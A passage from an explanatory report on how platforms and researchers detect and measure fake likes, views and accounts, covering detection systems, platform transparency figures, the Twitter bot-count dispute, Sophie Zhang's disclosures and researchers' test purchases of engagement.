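Sellers also appear to have reacted to SynchroTrap itself. The number of accounts it caught each week for Page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000. Cao and colleagues suspect that sellers had run short of accounts or paused to protect the ones they had left. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again after someone passed the test Facebook set to unlock them.

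### LEAS and YouTube comments

In their paper on YouTube comments, Li and colleagues describe Google's LEAS (Local Expansion at Scale). The program starts from accounts that YouTube has already identified as abusive, called seeds, and looks for their associates. CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, by contrast, need no prior knowledge of who is cheating.

LEAS first built an engagement graph from the previous 30 days of comments. Each point was an account, and a line joined two accounts that had commented on the same videos at around the same time. The line was heavier the more of these videos they had in common. At that time people could also comment through pages on Google+, Google's social network, and one person could own many pages. LEAS added weight to the lines between pages with the same owner.

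LEAS then examines the neighbourhood of each seed, leaving out accounts with more than 500 connections because few known spammers had that many. Li and colleagues link this to order sizes, as the sellers they looked at offered comments in packages of 15 to several hundred.

The next step, local spectral clustering, finds the accounts most closely tied to the seed. A short walk that starts at the seed and follows lines chosen at random tends to stay inside a tightly knit group, because most of the lines there lead to other members. LEAS calculates where such walks lead and uses the result to score each account. It then ranks the accounts by score, tries cutting the list at different points, and chooses the cut that leaves the smallest fraction of the group's lines leading outside.

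On the graph for 3 August 2015, 955 seeds led to about 24,000 accounts, or 25 per seed. More than one seed led to 8,500 of these accounts, and only one seed led to each of the other 15,500. Google staff reviewed random samples by hand:

- All 36 accounts sampled from those with several seeds were fake. Their most common age was between six and eighteen months, and the oldest had existed for more than six years, so a rule that distrusts new accounts would have missed many of them.
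- Of 100 accounts sampled from those with one seed, 98 were fake. This sample came only from tightly connected clusters.

The paper's 98% accuracy figure therefore doesn't apply to loosely connected clusters. Li and colleagues thought these clusters were more likely to involve people acting for a reward, and left detecting rewarded engagement to future work. Such engagement can be hard to identify. One of the two doubtful accounts, for example, posted both ordinary and suspicious comments, and the reviewers thought its owner might have been paid.

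LEAS starts from seed accounts that YouTube has already caught, so it can use one caught account to find many others, but it cannot find a seller if YouTube has never caught any of that seller's accounts. YouTube usually removed only that day's comments from the accounts it found, and closed accounts only when it was very confident that they were repeat offenders.

### Detection from outside the platforms

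Researchers outside the companies cannot see internet addresses, and on X they can no longer see who liked a post. They can see who reposted it, which links and hashtags an account used, and when. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this into a general method with four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely share by accident, such as reposting the same obscure tweets. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
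2. Connect each account to the items it used. Popular items count for less, because it is not suspicious for many people to mention the same celebrity.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair of accounts, and keep only the strongest links.
4. Pick out the groups that remain connected, and inspect them by hand.

One case study covered 11,669 accounts that had retweeted messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in the Syrian civil war. Each account needed at least ten retweets, and only the 0.5% of links between accounts that were most similar were kept. Two groups stood out, one that retweeted support for the organisation and one that retweeted attacks on it. A rule that keeps the top 0.5% will always find some links, even among unrelated accounts, so the size of such a network does not show how common fake engagement is.

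Fake engagement can be detected from the timing of posts instead of their content. Pacheco and colleagues searched 887,239 accounts that tweeted about 25 cryptocurrencies for groups that repeatedly posted or retweeted in the same half-hour periods. Some of the groups they found were talking up the price of a coin, apparently so that their operators could sell at a profit, and others were posting spam or advertising.

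Other researchers look for accounts that share the same links. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) compares several such tools, including one by Giglietto and colleagues that connects accounts only if they share the same link within a limited time. This approach also works on Facebook. The paper also covers a toolkit that detects accounts replying to the same tweet or posting identical text. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applied the method of Pacheco and colleagues to five kinds of shared material, including images.

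These methods detect coordination, which is not always deceptive. In data from a single day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags. All of them used Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Coordinated accounts can also be human when their purpose is deceptive. Pacheco and colleagues took three of their cases and ran a classifier that scores accounts individually. In two of the cases, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

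They checked accuracy by labelling accounts by hand. Among the retweeters, nearly every account in a suspicious group was coordinated. Precision was low in the cryptocurrency data, largely because many of the groups were coordinating on other subjects. Hand labels can be wrong, and Elmas and colleagues ask how anyone could tell a retweet bot from a football fan who uses an account only to retweet the club. Automatic labels can also be wrong. Of 797 black-market retweet accounts that also appeared in an earlier dataset, a classifier had labelled 133 as human.

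The method also misses accounts that work for a seller only occasionally, because they fail the minimum-activity test in step one. It misses accounts that act alone too, because there are no similar accounts to match them with.

### Likes in Twitter's deletion records

Researchers normally build coordination networks from posts that are still online, so accounts that delete their posts quickly can avoid detection. In 30 days of data from 2021, Torres-Lugo and colleagues found that 11.6 million accounts deleted about 1.2 billion tweets, counting only accounts that deleted at least ten in a day. Researchers without access to the deletion stream can estimate deletions from falls in an account's tweet total, but when Torres-Lugo and colleagues tested this method, it gave an average of 94 deletions a day for accounts that had actually made 171.

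They used the same stream and a version of the network method to find the 1,884 accounts that liked and unliked tweets in groups. In most of the clusters, several accounts liked and unliked tweets by one author, who later deleted them. One of these authors ran a fashion and advertising account with hundreds of thousands of followers. A tweet from another cluster promised readers more than 100 followers in half an hour for completing some tasks, which suggests an exchange scheme.

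The researchers had no confirmed list of fake likers to test these accounts against, so the best check they could make was whether Twitter later suspended them. By 12 September 2021, it had suspended 379 of the accounts, or 20%, compared with 7% of accounts that had deleted at least ten tweets on only one day of the study. The difference supports the suspicion, but Twitter may have suspended accounts for unrelated reasons, and the other 80% were still open or had closed without a suspension. The method would also miss an account that likes a tweet once and leaves the like in place. Most bought likes are probably left in place, since customers want the number to stay.

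Torres-Lugo and colleagues also identified 1,715 accounts that deleted tweets to post more than Twitter's limit of 2,400 a day. A few may have had permission to exceed the limit, as Amazon's customer-service account apparently did. The limit includes retweets, so deletion could also hide mass retweeting.

### Methods since 2024

The papers on CopyCatch, SynchroTrap and LEAS are at least ten years old, and the companies withheld important settings from them. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding and Han, 2026) is more recent and has one author at Meta and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It describes a program that tries to establish whether one account's activity influences another's, rather than only whether the two coincide. The program scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of coordinated accounts found. This experimental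 result doesn't show what Meta uses on Facebook.

Very active accounts share many popular items by chance, so a fixed similarity threshold flags them unfairly. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by comparing real accounts with a version of the data in which items were reassigned at random. In hashtag data from a Cuban influence operation, random assignment produced a typical similarity of about 0.2 out of 1 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, and more than 0.9 for two accounts with 500 each. A similarity of 0.74 was therefore highly suspicious for one pair of quiet accounts but ordinary for a busy pair.

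Silva and colleagues then combined this comparison across retweets, hashtags and links, and tested it on nine operations the platform had already exposed. Given one account from an operation and one ordinary account, the best version ranked the operation's account as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method was almost perfect on operations from Cuba and Venezuela, but worse than guessing on one from Iran.

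Even these figures leave out the hardest cases, because only 4,937 of the 9,822 accounts in the nine operations were active enough for the method to score. The test also concerned state propaganda, and commercial sellers of fake engagement may behave differently.

Operators also adapt by changing when their accounts post and imitating the language of real communities. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) try to use such changes to detect these accounts. They write each account's history as a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses, cut it into short segments, and measure how much each segment differs from the earlier ones. Human accounts changed moderately over time. Bots tended to change either very little or a great deal, and accounts in the same campaign often changed in similar ways.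 The differences were smaller in some campaigns, which the researchers link to the use of real people.

Language models have made identical text, one of the older signals, less useful for detecting fake engagement. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of the messaging service Telegram, argues that language models make the surface signs of a coordinated campaign easy to avoid. Sellers of comments benefit most, because a model can write a different comment for every account. Language models are less help in hiding accounts that like or repost in groups, because a like or repost contains no text to vary.

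## What the platforms report

Meta, X and Google all publish counts of what their detection systems take down. Facebook removed 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, when it had about 2.4 billion monthly users. X suspended almost 800 million accounts for spam in 2024, more than its number of active users. These totals do not measure how many fake accounts remained in use. To estimate that, Facebook and Twitter had staff review samples of accounts, and both companies have put the fake share at about 5% or less for years.

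### Fake accounts on Facebook

Meta counts two kinds of account as fake in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Some were created to break the rules, often for spam campaigns that make money. Others are personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or something non-human, such as a pet.

The number of fake accounts Facebook removes has varied widely, with 6.5 billion removed in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023, 4.33 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. The video advertising trade body VAB calculated these totals from Meta's quarterly figures, and PPC Land published them in July 2026. VAB's members compete with Facebook for advertising, but the underlying numbers are Meta's own. The table shows some quarterly removals alongside the share of users that Meta estimated to be fake at the time.

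| Quarter | Fake accounts removed | Estimated fake share |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 2.2 billion | 5% of monthly users |
| Q1 2025 | about 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The estimated shares for early 2025 come from Social Media Today. The figures for the second half of the year come from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. The removal figure for the first quarter of 2025 is derived from VAB's yearly total. Over the period, removals varied by a factor of three, while the estimated share ranged from 3% to 5%.

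In a written answer to British MPs, Meta (2026) added that its systems had found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed in the last quarter of 2025 before any user reported them. This figure covers only the fake accounts that Meta caught, so a system that missed half of all fake accounts could still score 99.9% if users reported few of the ones it missed.

Meta has since moved to half-yearly reports, and its report for the first half of 2026 lists only two areas where the prevalence of violations changed noticeably, nudity and violent content. If that statement covers fake accounts, their share probably stayed near 5%. The comparison with earlier figures may be inexact, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence.

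Meta leaves the sign-ups it blocks out of its total of removed accounts. Alex Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of analytics, explained in a company post in May 2019 that Facebook stops some attempts by refusing all traffic from a range of internet addresses, so it never learns how many accounts people at those addresses would have opened. It can only estimate that there are millions a day.

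An account that gets through sign-up counts toward the total even if it lasts only a few minutes. Schultz warned that crude attacks therefore distort the total. If someone opens a hundred million accounts in one burst, removals rise by a hundred million, even if Facebook closes the accounts before any user sees them. Removals could also fall by hundreds of millions, with no change in the number of fake accounts in use, if Facebook caught the same accounts just before sign-up instead of just after it.

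### How Meta estimates the share

Meta explains its estimate to investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The estimate there covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together, and it concerns people rather than accounts:

1. Meta estimates how many different people use at least one of the four services on a given day. Its models match accounts that seem to belong to one person, using signals such as similar device information, internet addresses and user names. Meta calibrates them against user surveys.
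2. Staff review a limited sample of accounts and judge which are "violating", meaning that somebody intends to use them to break the terms of service. Bots and spam accounts are examples. The reviewers look for information and behaviour that seem inauthentic, and they can see less on WhatsApp because its messages are encrypted.
3. Meta counts a person as fake only if all of that person's active accounts are violating.

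Somebody who runs 50 fake accounts and one genuine profile therefore adds nothing to the percentage, provided that Meta links the accounts. The percentage would also leave out many other people who supply fake engagement. Farooqi and colleagues found a million members of collusion networks liking posts on Facebook, and most of them were real people with real accounts, as are the owners of hijacked profiles.

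Meta used this method to estimate that less than 5% of its daily active people in the fourth quarter of 2025 consisted solely of violating accounts, which was higher than its previous estimate. Meta attributes the increase to a change of method in the same quarter, when it began to use new signals and to focus on each account's most recent activity. The change may also explain why the figure for Facebook alone rose from 4% to 5% that quarter, so neither rise is good evidence that fake accounts became more common.

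Meta warns that the true number of fake accounts may differ significantly from its estimate. It also puts the margin of error in its count of daily people at about 3%, which is not much smaller than the estimated share of fake accounts.

Until 2023, Meta's annual reports gave the percentages of Facebook's monthly active users that were false or duplicate accounts. The report for 2021 put false accounts at about 5% and duplicates, which are extra accounts belonging to someone who already has one, at about 11%. Meta later stopped publishing Facebook's monthly user count and reported only the number of people who use at least one of its services each day. VAB told advertisers that Meta had not published the number of false and duplicate accounts in its SEC filings since 2023. This is correct for Facebook alone but leaves out Meta's estimate for its four services together.

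The enforcement reports made the change later. They still gave fake accounts as a percentage of monthly users in the first quarter of 2025, but used daily users by the third, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Facebook last published both counts for December 2023, when it had 3.07 billion monthly and 2.11 billion daily users. With those numbers, 3% of monthly users is 92 million accounts and 4% of daily users is 84 million, so the percentage could rise while the number of fake accounts fell.

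### Why removals can exceed the number of users

The fake accounts in use on a given day are a stock, and removals are a flow. When arrivals and removals are in balance, a simple formula connects them:

fake accounts in use = new fake accounts per day × average number of days they survive.

Suppose a platform has 2 billion real daily users, and 12 million fake accounts get past its sign-up filter each day. The platform closes 11.4 million of them after ten minutes. The other 600,000 are better made and last 140 days on average. At any moment there are about 80,000 short-lived accounts and 84 million long-lived ones, so 4% of the accounts in use are fake. Yet the platform removes 12 million accounts a day, or 4.4 billion a year, more than twice its number of real users.

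The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes. In the second row, attackers open twice as many crude accounts. In the third, the better accounts survive twice as long.

| Case | Removed per year | In use | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.4 billion | 84 million | 4.0% |
| Twice as many crude accounts | 8.5 billion | 84 million | 4.0% |
| Better accounts last 280 days | 4.4 billion | 168 million | 7.8% |

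In the second case, removals almost double, although users would notice no difference. In the third, the problem doubles, but yearly removals return to their earlier total once the platform reaches its new balance. Almost all removed accounts have little effect on prevalence, which depends on a small group that the platform is slow to catch.

Facebook's own figures lead to a similar conclusion. If it still has about 2.1 billion daily users and 5% of them are fake, that is about 105 million fake accounts. Facebook removed about 12 million a day in the last quarter of 2025, so the average fake account would last roughly nine days. This calculation is rough because it leaves out fake accounts that nobody used on a given day. Lifespans also vary widely. Meta says it detects many fake accounts within minutes of their creation, while the retweet accounts that Elmas and colleagues studied on Twitter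 worked for between six months and two and a half years.

### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

Before it went public in 2013, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its monthly active users. In 2019 it replaced this measure with mDAU, the daily users who could see advertisements. It continued to report less than 5%, including for the first quarter of 2022, when it had 229 million mDAU.

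Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, described the method in a series of tweets on 16 May 2022. Every quarter, Twitter drew thousands of accounts at random from its mDAU, and more than one person reviewed each account against the company's rules on spam. The reviewers could see private data, including IP addresses, phone numbers and what the account did when it was active. Agrawal argued that outsiders could not repeat the review because, without this data, they could not tell which accounts were fake or which counted as mDAU. He wrote that the estimates for the previous four quarters had all been well under 5%.

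He was answering Elon Musk, who had agreed in April to buy Twitter for $44 billion and had waived the usual inspection of the company's books. On 13 May Musk announced that the deal was on hold until he saw evidence for the 5% figure, and he soon suggested that the share might be 20% or more. In July he tried to withdraw, claiming in part that Twitter had misled him about fake accounts, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. Both sides hired analysts, who used different populations and definitions in their estimates.

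One of Musk's complaints was that Twitter checked only 100 accounts a day. That comes to about 9,000 a quarter, which is enough. For a share near 5%, the sampling error of a random sample of *n* accounts is about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*),

or 4.3 percentage points for 100 accounts and 0.45 points for 9,000. The size of the platform hardly matters. A larger sample would not correct mistakes by the reviewers, however. If 10% of mDAU were fake and the reviewers recognised four in ten of those accounts, the estimate would be 4% whether they looked at 9,000 accounts or nine million. Twitter did not publish how often its reviewers disagreed or how well they did on accounts of known origin. Its filings did warn that the estimate involved significant judgment and that the true number could be higher.

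Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had been Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022, complained to the SEC and other US authorities that July. The Washington Post and CNN published the complaint on 23 August. Most of it dealt with security, but one part accused Agrawal of misleading the public about bots.

Zatko pointed out that Twitter removed accounts from mDAU once it had identified them as spam. mDAU was therefore Twitter's best attempt to list the accounts that were not bots, and the 5% covered only the fakes it had missed. Millions of other active accounts, some of them spam bots, were not counted in mDAU, but ordinary users still saw their posts. Zatko alleged that nobody at Twitter knew how many spam accounts the whole platform had. When he asked in 2021, the head of site integrity told him the company didn't really know. He added that executives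 could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing mDAU but had no comparable reward for reducing spam.

Agrawal told staff that the complaint was a false narrative full of inaccuracies, and Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance. But Zatko's and Twitter's statements about the denominator are compatible, because Twitter had always said that it stopped counting an account in mDAU after finding it to be fake. Its estimate may have been accurate for advertisers, who wanted to know how many of the people they paid to reach were real. It was a poor measure of the share of tweets, likes or retweets that came from bots, because accounts outside mDAU could still tweet, like and retweet.

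The judge allowed Musk to add Zatko's allegations to his case, but no court ruled on them. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, before the trial, and took the company private. This ended the quarterly reports to investors in which Twitter had published its estimate.

### X's 800 million suspensions

In September 2024, X published its first full transparency report under Musk. According to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*, the company suspended nearly 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, up from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. In March 2026, an X executive told British MPs that the company had suspended about 800 million accounts in 2024.

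Both numbers are correct, but they cover different things. X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* (2024) excludes spam from its main table and lists it separately, as Fortune noted at the time. The MPs' figure adds the spam suspensions for the first half of the year to those in X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*.

| Accounts suspended | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
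| Rules other than spam | 5,296,870 | 4,191,171 |
| Spam and platform manipulation | 463,960,085 | 335,675,897 |
| Of these, by human reviewers | 2,787,131 | 183,343 |

X's spam suspensions total 799,635,982. The 5.3 million suspensions have little to do with fake engagement, since more than half were for child safety violations and only 677,798 were for misleading and deceptive identities. Automated systems made nearly all the spam decisions, and the number made by people fell by 93% from the first half of the year to the second. X warns that its enforcement data may include accounts it suspended by mistake and does not account for violations it missed.

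In the same reports, X calculated that 0.0123% of posts in the first half of 2024 broke its rules. This figure also excludes spam, and it does not measure prevalence because it counts only posts on which X took action, so it would fall if X enforced its rules less.

The executive was Wifredo Fernández, X's head of government affairs for the Americas. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Edward Morello asked him how X could have removed 800 million accounts when it had only about 600 million active users. Fernández replied that the suspensions were permanent, that X did not include the accounts in its user numbers, and that it had caught many of them before they could post anything. He said X also blocked billions of attempts a day to create accounts.

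This explanation is consistent with the stock-and-flow example above. It does not show how many fake accounts remain among the 600 million, which Morello asked next. Fernández said X was "quite confident" that these users were authentic but gave no estimate or method. He did not know the 2024 academic study Morello cited, which put the inauthentic share at about 12%.

X suspended an average of about 2.2 million accounts a day for spam in 2024, more than four times the half a million a day that Agrawal reported in May 2022. The published figures don't show whether X became stricter, attacks increased, or X now counts as suspensions some accounts that Twitter used to lock or block at sign-up.

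Fernández (2026) reported in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, a letter of 24 April to the House of Commons science committee, that X suspended 465.9 million accounts for "platform manipulation and spam" from October 2023 to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "multiple accounts and coordination" from October 2024 to September 2025. X promised the MPs its data for 2025 "shortly".

The first total is hard to reconcile with X's own reports. X counted 464 million such suspensions for January to June 2024 alone, which leaves only two million for the other six months. But it suspended 335.7 million in the second half of 2024, about 56 million a month, and the period includes three of those months. The letter contains no explanation for the discrepancy, and X may have compiled the totals differently.

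The apparent 39% fall between the two years is no more reliable, because the category changed. X told California's attorney general in a report that it had combined its rules on spam, impersonation, scams and other inauthentic activity into a single Authenticity policy. "Multiple accounts and coordination" is only one heading in that policy. Another, "engagement spam", covers the inauthentic use of features such as likes to influence traffic. That heading is the closest to bought engagement, and Fernández gave no figure for it.

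X's other announcements in 2026 concerned much smaller groups. In July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In August it announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). In October, before the US midterm elections, it suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, 2026). These groups total about 255,000 accounts, roughly the number X suspended for spam every three hours in 2024.

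### YouTube's removals and corrected views

Google publishes quarterly totals of the channels and comments removed from YouTube. In the last quarter of 2023, YouTube removed about 20.6 million channels and 1.1 billion comments, most of them for spam. Like Facebook's removal figures, these totals count only what was removed during the period, and YouTube does not publish an estimate of how many spam channels or comments remain.

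YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. The rate was 0.16% to 0.18% when YouTube introduced it in 2021. It does not measure the share of views that are fake, because it is based on the content of the video, not on whether the viewer was a person or a bot.

YouTube removes fake views without saying how many. *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the French videos discussed above, reports that YouTube deleted two billion views from the channels of record companies such as Universal and Sony in December 2012. Press reports described this as a purge of fake views, though Billboard attributed much of the drop to old videos that the companies had moved to the music service Vevo.

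The researchers' hourly records of each video's public view count missed many removals. If YouTube removes 300 views in an hour when a video gains 500, the count rises by 200 and looks normal. The team therefore recorded the counts of about a thousand videos every five minutes, which showed how many removals the hourly records missed, and trained a model to estimate the missing removals in the larger set.

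After this adjustment, they found corrections on 90% of the channels and 61% of the videos. YouTube removed 0.5% of views, or about 22.5 million. More than 80% of the corrections fell on 20% of the videos.

The timing suggests that YouTube made most corrections in a daily batch. It removed a few dozen views across the whole sample in a typical hour but thousands between 4 and 6 p.m., peaking at more than 10,000 at 5 p.m. People watched most in the evening and at night. A video published in the morning could therefore collect fake views for most of a day, and most videos in YouTube's trending section were less than a day old.

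Castaldo and colleagues also found that channels with more real views had more fake ones, almost in proportion. The relationship explained 82% of the variation between channels (on a logarithmic scale). Their published formula gives fake views as about 59 times real views raised to the power 1.06. This cannot be right if fake views are 0.5% of the total, so they appear to have swapped the two quantities, but the finding does not depend on this. As with the late corrections, fake views may have brought in real ones, or popular channels may have attracted more bots. YouTube's filter may also have wrongly rejected a steady fraction of real views on all channels.

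Marciel and colleagues (2016), cited by Castaldo and colleagues, tested the filter by setting up their own YouTube channels and sending bots to watch the videos. They found that YouTube detected fake views more accurately on videos without advertising, and charged advertisers for almost all the fake views on videos with advertising. The Financial Times reported in 2015 that in one of their tests, bots watched a video 150 times. YouTube's public counter included 25 of these views, but Google charged for 91.

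### Fake likes and Sophie Zhang's disclosures

Twitter, Facebook and YouTube don't publish the percentage of likes, comments or shares that are fake. Meta occasionally gives a related total. For example, it said it removed more than 100 million fake Pages in 2024 for following accounts automatically. TikTok regularly reports how many fake likes and followers it removes or prevents, which suggests that platforms can count them, but its figures are also totals rather than percentages.

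The best-known figure from inside a platform came from Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook from 2018 until the company dismissed her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo for colleagues, which BuzzFeed News obtained, and in April 2021 she gave The Guardian a detailed account with internal documents.

Her most thoroughly documented case concerned Juan Orlando Hernández, then the president of Honduras. Over six weeks in the summer of 2018, 59,100 users liked his posts, and more than 78% of them were not real people. Zhang found that an administrator of his official Page also controlled hundreds of other Pages that looked like the profiles of ordinary Hondurans, and used them to like and share the president's posts. Facebook lets one person run many Pages, and each Page could like a post as if it were a separate person, so the operator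 needed very few accounts. An estimate of the share of accounts that were fake would therefore have barely reflected the scheme.

Zhang reported the network in August 2018. Facebook removed it in July 2019 and announced that it had taken down 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages run by people who managed social media for the Honduran government. In Azerbaijan, she found thousands of Pages linked to the ruling party that left abusive comments under posts by the opposition and independent media. Facebook acted there in October 2020, more than a year after her first report and shortly after her dismissal. In her memo, she also described inauthentic activity that helped politicians in several other countries, and wrote that her team had removed 10.5 million fake reactions and fans from prominent politicians in Brazil and the United States during the 2018 elections.

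Zhang mainly accused Facebook of acting quickly on cases that threatened its reputation in the United States or western Europe and leaving others to wait. She also wrote that she had often been left to decide alone which cases to pursue. Facebook told The Guardian that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and said it had taken down more than 100 networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour worldwide. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, responded to her memo on Twitter in 2020, writing that she was describing fake likes, which Facebook routinely removed with automated systems. He wrote that the company put the most urgent and harmful threats first, and that fake likes were not among them.

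In his reply, Rosen did not dispute that the likes were fake, and Facebook's takedowns in Honduras and Azerbaijan support Zhang's account of who was behind them. The 78% covers only Hernández's posts over six weeks, and Zhang investigated him because his engagement looked suspicious, so the figure is not an estimate for politicians in general or for Facebook as a whole. That same year, Facebook estimated that 3% to 5% of its monthly users were fake.

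## Test purchases by researchers

CopyCatch and similar programs can detect malicious accounts with few false positives, but nobody knows how many they miss. Test purchases help measure this because researchers buy engagement for posts that nobody has a reason to like, so they can treat whatever arrives as fake and count how much of it stays on the platform.

### Facebook like farms in 2014

In *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues created 13 Facebook Pages called "Virtual Electricity". The Pages had no posts or pictures, and their description read "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." The researchers promoted five Pages with Facebook's own advertisements, at up to $6 a day for 15 days. For each of the other eight, they ordered 1,000 likes from one of four "like farms", or sellers of Page likes. A program checked the Pages for new likes every two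 hours.

Two of the eight orders never arrived, although the researchers had paid in advance. The other six brought 4,453 likes, or 56% of the 8,000 ordered across all eight orders. The text of the 2014 paper gives the total as 4,523, but its table adds up to 4,453, the figure that also appears in the follow-up study, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017).

Three of the farms delivered in bursts. AuthenticLikes, for example, sent likes from more than 700 accounts within four hours and then stopped. BoostLikes, the most expensive, delivered 621 likes steadily over 15 days. Its accounts had a median of 850 friends and were often friends with one another, so they either belonged to real people or imitated them well. A month after the campaigns, about 98% of the farms' accounts were still open. Only one BoostLikes account had been closed, compared with 73 from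 the other three farms.

The advertisements brought another 1,769 likes, which also looked odd. An advertisement aimed at the whole world got 96% of its likes from India. The median person who responded to the advertisements had liked between 600 and 1,000 Pages, depending on the campaign, compared with 34 in a random sample of 2,000 Facebook users. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that farm accounts may click on advertisements and like Pages nobody paid them to like, to resemble ordinary users, but they found no direct evidence that the likes came from farms. The Pages also carried a message asking people not to like them, which deterred the customers an ordinary advertiser would attract. The result therefore doesn't show that Facebook advertising mostly brings fake likes.

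### Fake views on YouTube and other video sites

Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, did the same with views, but used their own bots instead of a seller's. This is the test of YouTube's filter mentioned in the previous section. The bots watched videos that the researchers had uploaded to YouTube, Dailymotion, Vimeo, the German site Myvideo.de and the Brazilian site TV UOL. The videos had meaningless titles so that nobody would look for them, and 209 of them on YouTube attracted only 21 outside views in three months.

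When a bot at one internet address watched a single video hundreds of times a day, YouTube's public counter rejected every view. Dailymotion counted at least 85% of the views, and the other three sites counted more than 95%. YouTube was less successful against other bots, counting about 2% to 40% of their views in one set of tests, depending on how the bots behaved, and more than 73% in another.

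A filter that rejected every view would score perfectly on this test, so the researchers also measured false positives. YouTube failed to count 2.4% of 330 views by volunteers recruited through social media and 10.3% of 599 views by people recruited through a site that pays for small tasks. The 10.3% may overstate YouTube's mistakes, since its rules could have justified rejecting some of the paid views.

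On videos with advertising, the public counter included about 7% of the bots' views, while YouTube's separate counter of views that earned money included 82%. YouTube's support staff had told users that such gaps arise because some people watch the advertisement but not the video, but the bots watched both to the end. More than 11 months after the experiment, YouTube had not corrected the counter of views that earned money. These results are over ten years old, and YouTube has since changed what it counts as a view.

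### The Riga centre's series

The Riga centre has run test purchases six times, in 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. Bay and Fredheim (2022), in *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*, give the fullest account of the method, which has changed only in details:

1. The researchers register fake accounts of their own and publish trivial, non-political posts from them. In 2025 they published 126 posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms.
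2. They order likes, comments, shares and views for these posts from several sellers.
3. They count what has arrived after 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and record every account they can identify as having delivered it.
4. Four weeks after the purchase, they count the engagement again. They also check which of the accounts still exist, after four weeks in most years and five in 2025.
5. They report a random sample of the accounts to each platform (between 50 and 150 in 2021), and check five days later how many have gone.
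6. They send the main results to the companies and ask for comments.

NATO StratCom COE spends no more than about €300 a time, to limit its support for the sellers, and checks that no real users join in. It normally uses only its own posts, but has made a few exceptions. In 2019 it bought likes and comments such as "Hello!" for old New Year's greetings and similar posts by European commissioners. In 2020 it did the same for two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, who had agreed to the test, according to the centre. The Star's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators* (2020) reported that the senators' verified accounts were still open to manipulation shortly before the presidential election.

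Bay and Fredheim (2019), in *Falling Behind*, had already compared verified accounts with the centre's own. Facebook removed 27% of the fake likes on verified accounts and 5% of those on the centre's accounts. Twitter removed 37% of the fake comments on the centre's posts but only 1% of those on verified accounts' posts. Bay and Fredheim concluded that verified accounts were no better protected overall.

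The size and mixture of the purchases changed a great deal from year to year.

| Year | Sellers | Spent | Fake engagement received | Views as a share of it | Accounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | €300 | 54,380 | 37% | 18,739 |
| 2020 | 3 | €300 | 337,768 | 96% | 8,036 |
| 2021 | 3 | €279 | 114,061 | 82% | 9,846 |
| 2022 | 5 | €168 | 27,309 | 58% | 6,564 |
| 2024 | 6 | €58 | 24,258 | 34% | 6,632 |
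| 2025 | 10 | €252 | 99,045 | 28% | 30,011 |

The 2019 figures cover Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. The centre added TikTok in 2020, the Russian network VKontakte in 2021 and Bluesky in 2025.

### How much survived

The next table gives the share of the fake engagement that was still online after four weeks.

| Year | Facebook | X (Twitter) | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 96.5% | 74.2% | 97.2% |
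| 2021 | 98.5% | 83.4% | 92.4% |
| 2022 | 99.5% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| 2024 | 93.5% | 61.9% | 78.7% |
| 2025 | 79.4% | 43.4% | 56.2% |

X removed the most purchased engagement in every edition. Much less of it survived on all three platforms in 2025 than in 2022, but a customer who bought 1,000 Facebook likes could still expect nearly 800 to remain after a month.

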